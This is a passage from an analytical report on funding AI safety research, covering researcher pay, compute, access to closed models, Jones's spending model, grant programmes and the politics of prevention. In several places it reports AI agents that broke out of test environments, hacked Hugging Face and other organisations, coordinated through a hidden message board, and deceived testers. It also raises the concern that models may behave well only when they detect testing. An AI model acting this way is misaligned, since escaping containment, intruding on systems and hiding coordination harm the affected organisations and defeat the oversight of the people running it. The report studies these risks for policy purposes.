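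| ETO | A very large collection of research articles | A very broad definition covering safety, security and related concerns | About 45,000 articles, a small fraction of AI research |

The conference figures show the trend best because the same method was used for every year. Safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, while other papers at these conferences rose from 6,518 to 11,505. Safety's share grew, but the absolute gap also widened, with almost eight additional papers on other topics for every additional safety paper.

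Companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than universities did. That comparison probably overstates the companies' focus on safety, because they have a commercial reason to keep capability findings secret and lose less by publishing safety findings.

None of these counts gives the number of people who work on safety full-time. Papers are better evidence of what the field rewards than of how many people it employs, because an academic may write one safety paper a year among five others, and a company researcher may work on guardrails all year and publish nothing.

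### Pay and equity

Frontier companies pay researchers partly in equity, which can become worth millions of dollars. Universities and nonprofits have no shares to offer. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

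Equity also affects when people leave. Anthropic's employees must work there for six months before their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after four months, so he left with no Anthropic stock, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Both men left despite the financial cost, and their cases can't show how many colleagues stayed because of it.

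Funders can narrow the pay gap. Paying 100 researchers $2 million each to make up for the equity they gave up would cost $200 million, or about 11 percent of what philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for the best people.

The full cost would be higher because researchers already working at those nonprofits would expect similar pay, and the companies could raise their own offers. Anthropic alone has enough cash to outbid every safety funder for anyone it badly wanted to keep. But a nonprofit can realistically hope to pay enough that a researcher who prefers its work can afford to take the job.

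Pay also does more to explain which employer researchers choose than which subject they study. Frontier companies employ safety researchers too, so someone at Anthropic can study guardrails and still own shares in the company. High pay draws people into these companies, and the companies' incentives then help determine how many of them work on safety.

### Computing power

Safety researchers outside AI companies can rent chips, so funding addresses their lack of compute fairly directly. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries, and some companies donate compute.

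Safety organizations have difficulty matching the scale of frontier AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who led the *International AI Safety Report*, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it, according to Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Anthropic spent about that much on compute every four days in the first half of 2026.

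How much this matters depends on the research. A team can test a filter, or study how a small model works inside, with a modest number of chips. But it would need to train a frontier-sized model to find out whether a new training method still works at that scale, and very few organisations can afford to do so. LawZero's plan is among the more expensive ones, and Bengio says it hopes to secure billions more.

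### Access to closed models

Outsiders can pay to use a company's public model, but they don't get its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), its training data or the company's unreleased models. A researcher who suspects that a model learned a harmful aim during training may need all three.

Unreleased models can be considerably stronger than public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR, an independent evaluator, to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models averaged about 5 points higher on an index of AI capability. Outsiders who tested the best public Claude model during those months were usually testing a weaker system than Anthropic's staff were using.

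A company may refuse to give researchers access to its model at any price, because a leak could help rivals or give criminals the weights. Researchers can study open-weight models instead, which anyone can download and examine, but their findings may not hold for a stronger closed model. To study the closed model itself, they need the company's permission. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped with an independent investigation. Redwood's grants paid for expertise, but the investigators also needed records of what the agents had done.

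A law could do more than a grant here. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development. This would close the gap between internal and public models, though it wouldn't give outsiders the weights. It could also tempt a company to release a model before its guardrails were ready, so its own staff could use it.

Insiders can't freely share what they see, either. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following procedure. The three say they acted within their remit, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. In a letter to the board, they warned that the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts could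 become unreadable to human supervisors. Safety researchers read this text to catch errors, so if that happens, even employees with full access will lose one of their best ways of checking a model.

### Measures of success

A capability researcher can change a model, run a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and often learn within days whether the score went up. Colleagues accept the score, and it looks good in a paper or a job application. A safety researcher often has to show that something will not happen, even in situations nobody has tried. A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may be safe, or it may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

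Some safety work does offer quick feedback. The developer of a filter can count the known attacks it stops and the harmless requests it blocks. If researchers prefer problems with scores, they should do more of this kind of work, and there is some sign that they do. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, safety papers from companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while risks that appear after release got little attention. But companies may also have chosen those topics because they help sell products.

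Researchers also disagree about which safety problems matter most. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists in industry, universities and civil society to rate 105 technical research areas by importance and by how likely work on them was to succeed. Its stated reason was that earlier reviews had not ranked research directions, which left newcomers and funders likely to follow the most visible laboratories or the prevailing approach. A student can use such a ranking to choose a topic, but not to judge three years later whether the work made any system safer.

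A funder can pay for better safety tests and for independent teams to attack a proposed guardrail. Getting researchers to agree on how to measure safety is harder, because a measure becomes a standard only when rival groups trust it enough to judge their own work by it. Until they do, a researcher who moves from capability to safety work gives up a clear record of success for one that colleagues may dispute.

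### Publication and prestige

Academics need papers at respected venues to get jobs and tenure. If those venues rejected safety research, a young academic would take a serious risk by doing it. That worry was more plausible in 2019, when the three main machine learning conferences accepted nine safety papers in total, than in 2026, when ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999.

Universities also produce a great deal of this research. ETO's *AI safety* tabulates publications from 2019 to 2024, and the five organisations with the most safety articles are all academic. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, cited about 90 times each on average. These figures use ETO's broad definition of AI safety, and they don't show how many safety papers reviewers rejected or how hiring committees regarded the authors. Still, they make it hard to argue that leading venues are closed to the subject.

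Researchers probably have a harder time getting tenure when their work doesn't fit into a conference paper. A three-year attempt to prove that a guardrail works may fail and leave an assistant professor with little to show a tenure committee. Even if a funder pays for the professorship, other academics decide who gets tenure.

Prestige within the safety field also leads people towards frontier companies. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) writes that having a mentor at one of these companies is highly valued, and has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a company job. This is one observer's impression, not a finding based on a count. If it is right, some programmes that funders support to add safety researchers also supply recruits to frontier companies, where they may or may not continue to work on safety.

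### Short grants

A researcher who leaves a company for a nonprofit may depend on a grant that runs out in two or three years. Redwood's latest funding covers two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, received $68 million from Coefficient Giving for three years. A new group with one small grant offers its staff much less security than either of these large, established organisations.

Funders can also disappear. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had a charitable fund that supported AI safety research. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. A researcher with a family and a mortgage could reasonably turn down a grant-funded job even if it paid well.

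Longer grants would solve much of this problem, but they leave the funder less flexibility. A funder that expects AI to change the world within a few years may be reluctant to commit ten years of funding to one team. It could instead promise a year's notice before ending support, or hold a reserve to pay staff if a grant isn't renewed.

Company safety jobs are not very secure either. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to study how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Equity makes such a job more valuable, but it doesn't protect the research programme.

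### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Many safety researchers get around the access problem by joining a frontier company. Even Bengio, who wants them to leave, concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to help Anthropic design Claude's character (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The job let him help shape the model directly, which no grant could have done.

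Some insiders stay although they consider the danger extreme. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports his view that the company is trying its best but has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Coxon says people usually stay at Anthropic because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. He rejects that reasoning as a gamble no private company should take.

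Staff can also try to change the industry from within. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement shows that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

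Other insiders concluded that they could do more outside the labs. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. Benton blames competition for every frontier company's underinvestment in safety (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards and blamed the industry's culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction, so the departures weren't limited to people who are.

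On October 8, Bengio urged researchers at frontier companies who truly prioritise safety to leave. He argues that company safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also says that groups without shareholders, such as LawZero, lack people and time. Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he can also offer these researchers somewhere else to work. Coxon's testimony only partly supports him. Coxon fears that pressure will lead teams to cut corners, but told the news site Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead.

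Scott Alexander argued against such appeals in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop, and their safety-minded employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. As Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander wants people to work for a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Much of humanity's chance of survival would then depend on how well the companies handle a race, and he thinks they will handle it better with safety-minded people on staff. On this argument, a mass departure would slightly improve the chance of a pause but sacrifice the more likely route to survival.

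Mowshowitz presumes the opposite, that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop unless there is a very good reason to continue, and should tell others to stop too. He considers it obvious that public resignations work, and Coxon's did attract enormous attention. But attention does not by itself slow the race or improve guardrails, and neither side can yet show how many departures it would take to change a company's plans.

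The two positions are easier to reconcile if the advice depends on the researcher's job. Coxon trained new models, so his departure did not directly reduce guardrail research. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of that research, and the researcher loses access to its closed models. The loss is smaller if the researcher joins an evaluator that companies allow to test their models, and larger if the work requires using unreleased systems daily. Alexander's objection is therefore strongest for safety staff whose work depends on access, while Bengio's appeal is strongest for people who improve capabilities and for safety staff whose employer ignores their findings.

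Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. An employee's threat to resign is more believable when good jobs exist elsewhere. Well-paid positions outside the companies could therefore improve safety inside them, even if few people take those jobs. Coefficient Giving is trying to create more such positions through Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new safety organisations and sees frontier company staff as promising candidates.

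A researcher who quits an AI company to speak freely may find that the next employer depends on donors whose wealth is tied to the old one. Douglas argues that safety organisations are already too inclined to cooperate with AI companies, and expects this to increase as more of the organisations' funding comes from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation.

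## How much is worth spending, and how early?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate how much a society should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year) to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones asks whether a similar sacrifice would be worthwhile to reduce it.

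American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. That figure counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, without giving any weight to future generations.

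### Jones's model

In the model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of T years. Society divides its income between consumption and lowering that risk. It has found the best division when one more dollar spent on safety would cost people as much enjoyment now as it would add in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where

- s is the share of GDP that goes to lowering the risk, and 1 − s is the share people consume;
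- η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent;
- δ is the chance that AI kills everyone;
- v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by what a person consumes in a year.

For a rough answer, Jones puts in low values. An η of 0.01 means that 1 percent more spending would lower a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The risk δ is 1 percent. A life worth $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 makes v about 180. The result is

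0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and because s is so small, s / (1 − s) is nearly the same as s. The rough answer is therefore 1.8 percent of GDP.

The fuller version describes how the risk falls as spending grows. In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent if society spends nothing, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, a second year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left, and so on. The period lasts ten years. Jones first solves this with an approximation:

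s ≈ W − 1 / (ξ × T)

W is society's willingness to pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. After ten years the average person has fewer years left to live, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing a 1 percent risk is then worth 1.2 years of GDP. Only half of that risk is removable, so W is 0.60. The symbol ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, here 0.5, so the second term is 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.20. The approximation gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, or 40 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

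That figure is too high because the approximation works only when spending is small. It understates how fast returns fall as society uses up the best ways to lower the risk. It also treats each lost dollar of consumption as equally harmful, although under Jones's assumptions people living on 60 percent of their income would value an extra dollar 2.8 times as highly. Correcting the first error lowers the answer to about 21 percent, and correcting both gives Jones's numerical optimum of 15.8 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, the approximation gives 10 percent and the exact solution 8.3 percent.

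| Case | Best share of GDP per year | Risk without spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 1% | 0.67% |
| Half the risk | 8.3% | 0.5% | 0.39% |
| Twice the risk | 23.2% | 2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 1% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 1% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 1% | 0.78% |

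Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The average optimum was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in 33.1 percent of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to lower it. For example, the baseline optimum drops to zero if spending one year's GDP would eliminate a tenth of the removable risk instead of half. Fewer than 2 percent of the runs had an optimum between zero and 1 percent of GDP, so modest changes in the assumptions can shift the best choice from a very large programme to no spending.

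### A cost counted once

The baseline result fails a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $136,000, at today's GDP of $86,000 per person. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 to each person even if a life is valued at the full $10 million.

The mismatch arises because Jones values a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the optimal spending in the baseline case is zero. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the optimum is roughly 8 percent of GDP. With the same correction, the rough answer becomes 1.8 percent of a single year's GDP spread over the decade, or about $56 billion a year.

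More than a third of the simulations would therefore favour spending nothing. Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases does not follow from the model as it stands, though it could still be true if the risk is higher or spending works better than Jones assumed.

### Risk, lives and the effect of money

Jones's 1 percent is well below the medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York cautions against trusting such surveys because people judge small probabilities badly and the wording of a question can shift the answer. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has also complained that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. After the correction above,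 whether a vast programme is justified depends on whether the risk is 1 or 5 percent.

The value of a life is better established, but governments don't apply it consistently. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. Chevalier roughly estimates that American spending of about $3 billion lowered the chance of a fatal strike on the country over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's figure. Yet the public likes asteroid defence, and only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA shouldn't do it.

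Chevalier suggests that people may not see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also let others pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Low spending is evidence of what governments are willing to pay, but it doesn't show that spending more would be a waste.

The assumed effect of spending, η, is the weakest premise. Jones's rough calculation uses an η of 0.01, while the baseline solution uses 0.275, more than 27 times as large. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches 1.8 percent again by making spending ten times as effective and the risk a tenth as large. None of these values comes from data, and Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence there is that such spending works. The effect can hardly be measured directly, because nobody can observe a fall from 1 to 0.67 percent in the chance of something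 that can happen only once.

A break-even calculation needs fewer assumptions. At $10 million per life, and counting only American lives, the $1.85 billion that philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026 would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 1.8 million. At the lower value implied by asteroid defence, the reduction would have to be one in 138,000. Both reductions seem small for research on a risk that many experts put above 1 percent. The current budget is therefore easy to defend, and so is a larger one, but this calculation doesn't determine how large the budget should be.

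### Why a justified total is not a research budget

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said the right figure was far above anything spent now. A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, presents his range of 1 to 8 percent as what the country should spend on AI safety. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so three of them mean a factor of 1,000.)

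Guardrail research could not absorb $310 billion a year. Dividing that among the nearly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey, including those with no interest in safety, would give each more than $15 million a year. The money would mostly raise pay and chip prices without adding researchers or chips.

Jones's total also covers far more than research. It includes anything that lowers the risk at the expense of consumption, such as better computer security, defences against engineered viruses, or income lost because a country slows AI down. In the Covid-19 comparison, most of the 4 percent was likewise economic activity that never took place. Lashkari adds that most proposals for lowering AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so a safety budget is hard to separate from a decision about speed.

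A funder also needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve, which a national total doesn't show. The first good team to study a neglected problem may be worth many times its cost, even if the hundredth adds almost nothing. Jones's model calculates the effects of the first billion dollars and the first trillion from the same smooth curve, so it can't represent an early project that is unusually valuable for its cost.

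### Spending now or later

Funders who spend money on guardrails today give up the return they could earn by investing it first. If a funder invests $100 at 7 percent a year, it has $114 after two years, so waiting is better if a dollar of research is at least 87 percent as useful then as it is now.

Coefficient Giving believes money is worth more now than later, because organisations need time to hire, plan and expand, and later funding cannot make up for lost time. The foundation also expects much more money to reach the field, and wants to build groups that can use it well. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will expand rigorous research on alignment under the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

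Redwood Research shows what early money can buy. Coefficient awarded the group $36.6 million in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July, Redwood already had people who understood how to control AI systems. Its chief scientist spent six days working with two METR researchers on OpenAI's premises. A grant made in August could have paid for those six days but would have come too late to develop the expertise they required.

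Some research takes years whatever its budget. Several teams can at the same time try different ways of proving that a guardrail works, but none can check in a month whether it still works after a year of attacks. Early findings also have more time to spread and can protect every system that developers build afterwards.

Funders who spend later have better information. Lashkari points out that people learn what kind of disaster is likely while they adopt the technology. For example, the OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board before they reached systems outside their test environment. Funders can now study this failure in detail, which they couldn't do in 2024. If they had already committed their money for five years to a less relevant problem, it would be hard to redirect.

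Money spent later may also buy more research, because AI agents may do much more work per dollar in two years. But capability teams can buy the same labour, so cheaper research does not by itself let safety research catch up. People must also check the agents' work and be able to notice if an untrustworthy system has done careless or misleading safety research, and they need training before the cheaper labour becomes available.

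It is uncertain how much money will be available later. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, forecasts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned listings, according to The Next Web. Only part of that would go to safety. The underlying estimate assumes $370 billion in charitable assets, paid out at 10 percent a year. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and its founders 80 percent of their equity.

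A fund that holds AI shares will grow fastest if AI advances quickly, which is when it will need the money most. But an accident serious enough to make guardrails urgent could cause those shares to crash. A donor who wants to wait before giving can reduce this risk by selling some AI shares now and holding the proceeds in other assets.

Which early investments make sense depends on how soon powerful AI is expected. If it is three years away, a five-year doctorate will finish too late, while a three-month course or a new organisation can still help. A funder that is unsure of the timing can pay now for training, new teams and slow experiments, and keep a reserve for compute and AI labour. The case for waiting is strongest for things that money can buy at short notice, and weak for experienced people.

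### Why prevention earns politicians little

Governments could outspend every philanthropist, but elected officials have less to gain from preventing a disaster than from helping its victims. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this in 3,141 American counties. For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, it compared the vote for the president's party with the previous three years of federal relief and preparedness spending on floods, storms, earthquakes and fires. It compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result.

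When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

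The $15 is an average for projects the government chose to fund, so the next project might return less. The study also can't prove that votes caused the imbalance in spending. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so a long wait for results was probably not the main reason they failed to reward preparedness. Among relief programmes, they rewarded payments to individuals but not collective help such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for AI guardrails, because people don't receive individual payments when harm is prevented.

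Voters may nevertheless want prevention. Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent relief, and that a majority supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. The researchers object that Healy and Malhotra inferred preferences from votes without asking people what they wanted.

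Both findings can be true, because a voter can favour flood defences in a survey and never learn that the president paid for one. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If voters support prevention but don't hear about it, officials who want to fund guardrails should publicise specific projects and the failures they caught, as a tester does when it reports a flaw that a company then fixed.

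After the Hugging Face hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the importance of AI to American voters rose as much in one week of autumn 2026 as in the whole previous year, according to polling quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Most voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, but a politician could lose more votes over prices or health care than over AI.

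### Did the 2026 incidents bring new money?

The Hugging Face break-in took place from July 11 to 13, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for 'radical transparency'*. By early August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported deceptive behaviour by agents it was testing. Substantial funding for safety followed, but much of that funding had other causes.

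Coefficient made its large August commitments a month after the hack, but it attributes its faster giving to forecasts that powerful AI will arrive sooner and to an expected influx of new donors. Its giving had already more than doubled in 2025, and staff began a project to speed up grants in the spring of 2026. The incidents may have helped particular applicants, since Coefficient approved one grant 12 days after the first conversation, but they can't explain an increase that began a year earlier.

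Britain offers clearer evidence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the country's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". A government would be very unlikely to create a unit with that remit if no such incidents had happened. The sum, about $53 million, is much smaller than what philanthropists expect to give this year. It is also mostly for response, the kind of spending that voters rewarded in Healy and Malhotra's study.

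The same budget gave the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, nearly twice its usual annual budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to concern about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The incidents may have increased the amount, but the government had other reasons to act. It had already given the institute £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) notes that the trade body had asked for more money for the institute in its budget submission. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the package by citing threats to infrastructure from cyberattacks and biology as well as AI. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

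Another £60 million was for the National Cyber Shield, a network of defensive AI agents. The government had first announced that plan in May, two months before the hack, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences, but this was only a request.

The incidents therefore seem to have caused one modest new programme and perhaps enlarged others. They don't account for the whole rise in safety money in 2026, because some of that growth was already under way. Funders could make the incidents' effect clearer by publishing the budgets they had planned in June.

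### What "before" can still mean

It is too late to build guardrails before any AI system does something dangerous, because OpenAI's agents have already stolen information from a real company. One of the models involved was unreleased, and this happened while OpenAI was still testing it, so testing before public release would have come too late to prevent the theft. A guardrail against such behaviour has to work from the first time a company runs a capable agent, even internally.

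The incidents were far from the catastrophe in Jones's model. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and the British AI minister told The Indian Express that the deceptive actions in his institute's tests had failed and that staff had stopped them quickly. People could investigate, repair the damage and change the next test, which would not be possible after an engineered pandemic or if AI systems permanently escaped human control.

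It is therefore most useful to set a separate deadline for each danger. A guardrail is early enough if it works before anyone runs a system that could cause the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent. For agents that break out of a test environment, that deadline passed in July 2026 at the latest, and research can now only reduce the number and severity of further cases. The safeguards that companies added in 2025 suggest that the deadline for help with biological weapons may already have arrived. The deadline for systems that people could not stop or correct still appears to be ahead.

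A funder can decide when to spend by counting back from the date each dangerous system may exist. If a method needs two years of research and one of testing, and the system may exist in three years, the money has to arrive now. If the system may exist in one year, the same grant would be too late for that system, though it could still protect people from every later system of that kind. For that first year, the funder would do better to pay for guardrails that already partly work, such as filters and monitors, and for people to run and repair them.

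## Do grants bring researchers in, and what limits them?

A grant pays before the work is done, so researchers can leave a salaried job without risking their savings on the result. It can cover a salary, computing power and the months of study needed to change fields.

Research funders have usually paid for the first two and left scientists to bear the third. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, the economist Kyle Myers (2019) knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus, because agencies almost always expect the money to produce research straight away. Some AI safety funders now offer such grants, alongside several other kinds.

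### The programmes on offer in 2026

The table draws on Coefficient Giving for Resolution and the mathematicians' institute, and on Manifund for BlueDot, AI Forge and Nvidia. The Alignment Project figures come from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

| Programme | Size | Who receives it |
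|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27M; 60 projects in the first round | Teams in eight countries, who also get compute and mentoring |
| Resolution | $160M from Coefficient | One new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | An initial $10M from Coefficient | Leading mathematicians |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 1,181 grants, about $3,000 each on average | People with small projects, including events and travel |
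| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | 95 grants, about $59,000 each on average | People switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity |
| AI Forge | About $1.5M per award, over one year | Teams led by American universities |
| Nvidia's pledge | Compute that Nvidia values at $250M, over five years | British researchers who study the safety and security of AI agents |

The Alignment Project made its first awards to 60 teams in February 2026. The awards averaged at most £450,000, and less if the organisers kept some of the £27 million for a second round planned for that summer. Funding this many teams allows many ideas to be tested at once, and scientists at the AI Security Institute mentor the teams, which should help people new to the subject.

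Resolution received $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole fund. With that much money, it can offer long contracts and run experiments that a small team could not afford. But Coefficient is also risking a lot of money on one group's judgment. To hire quickly, Resolution will probably recruit some staff from other safety organisations, and those hires would not enlarge the field.

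Tsimerman's institute has a better chance of attracting people who would never have applied for a safety job. He holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and mathematicians may take a problem more seriously when a colleague of that standing works on it. The risk is that they will choose the safety problems that make good mathematics, whether or not those problems matter for real systems.

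BlueDot's grants are the cheapest way to find out who is interested. BlueDot decides on a Rapid Grant in 5 days on average and on a Career Transition Grant in 12. A few thousand dollars can pay for a first project that shows whether a student is good at the work, but it will not persuade anyone to leave a frontier company. The larger grants replace a salary for some months, which covers the gap that Myers complained about.

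AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them robust. Its awards are large for a university team but last only a year. A professor could use one to hire a postdoctoral researcher, but it would not cover the several years a new student needs to complete a doctorate.

Nvidia's gift provides compute but not salaries, so it mainly helps people who already have a salary from somewhere else. Spread evenly, it comes to $50 million of compute a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in a day. That could still transform the work of a university group that now rents a handful of chips. The gift probably costs Nvidia less than $250 million, since Nvidia makes the chips.

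### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The best evidence on whether money changes what scientists study comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets aside $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow subjects such as brain tumours in children. Myers collected data on the scientists who applied to these targeted competitions and to other NIH programmes, and on what they published before and after.

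To test whether winning a grant made a difference, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. A plain comparison of winners and losers would mislead, because the winners may be better scientists. Myers found that winners published more and that their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

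In the second part of the study, Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He knew how much each competition offered, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists skip a competition far from their own work but enter an equally distant one with more money, the difference indicates how much money it takes to offset the distance. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 percent, a change that is common in the data. No common type of NIH grant is that large. In an early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers instead estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

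*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that whether scientists applied for a grant depended much more on how close its topic was to their existing work than on its budget. Being among the 1 percent of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants.

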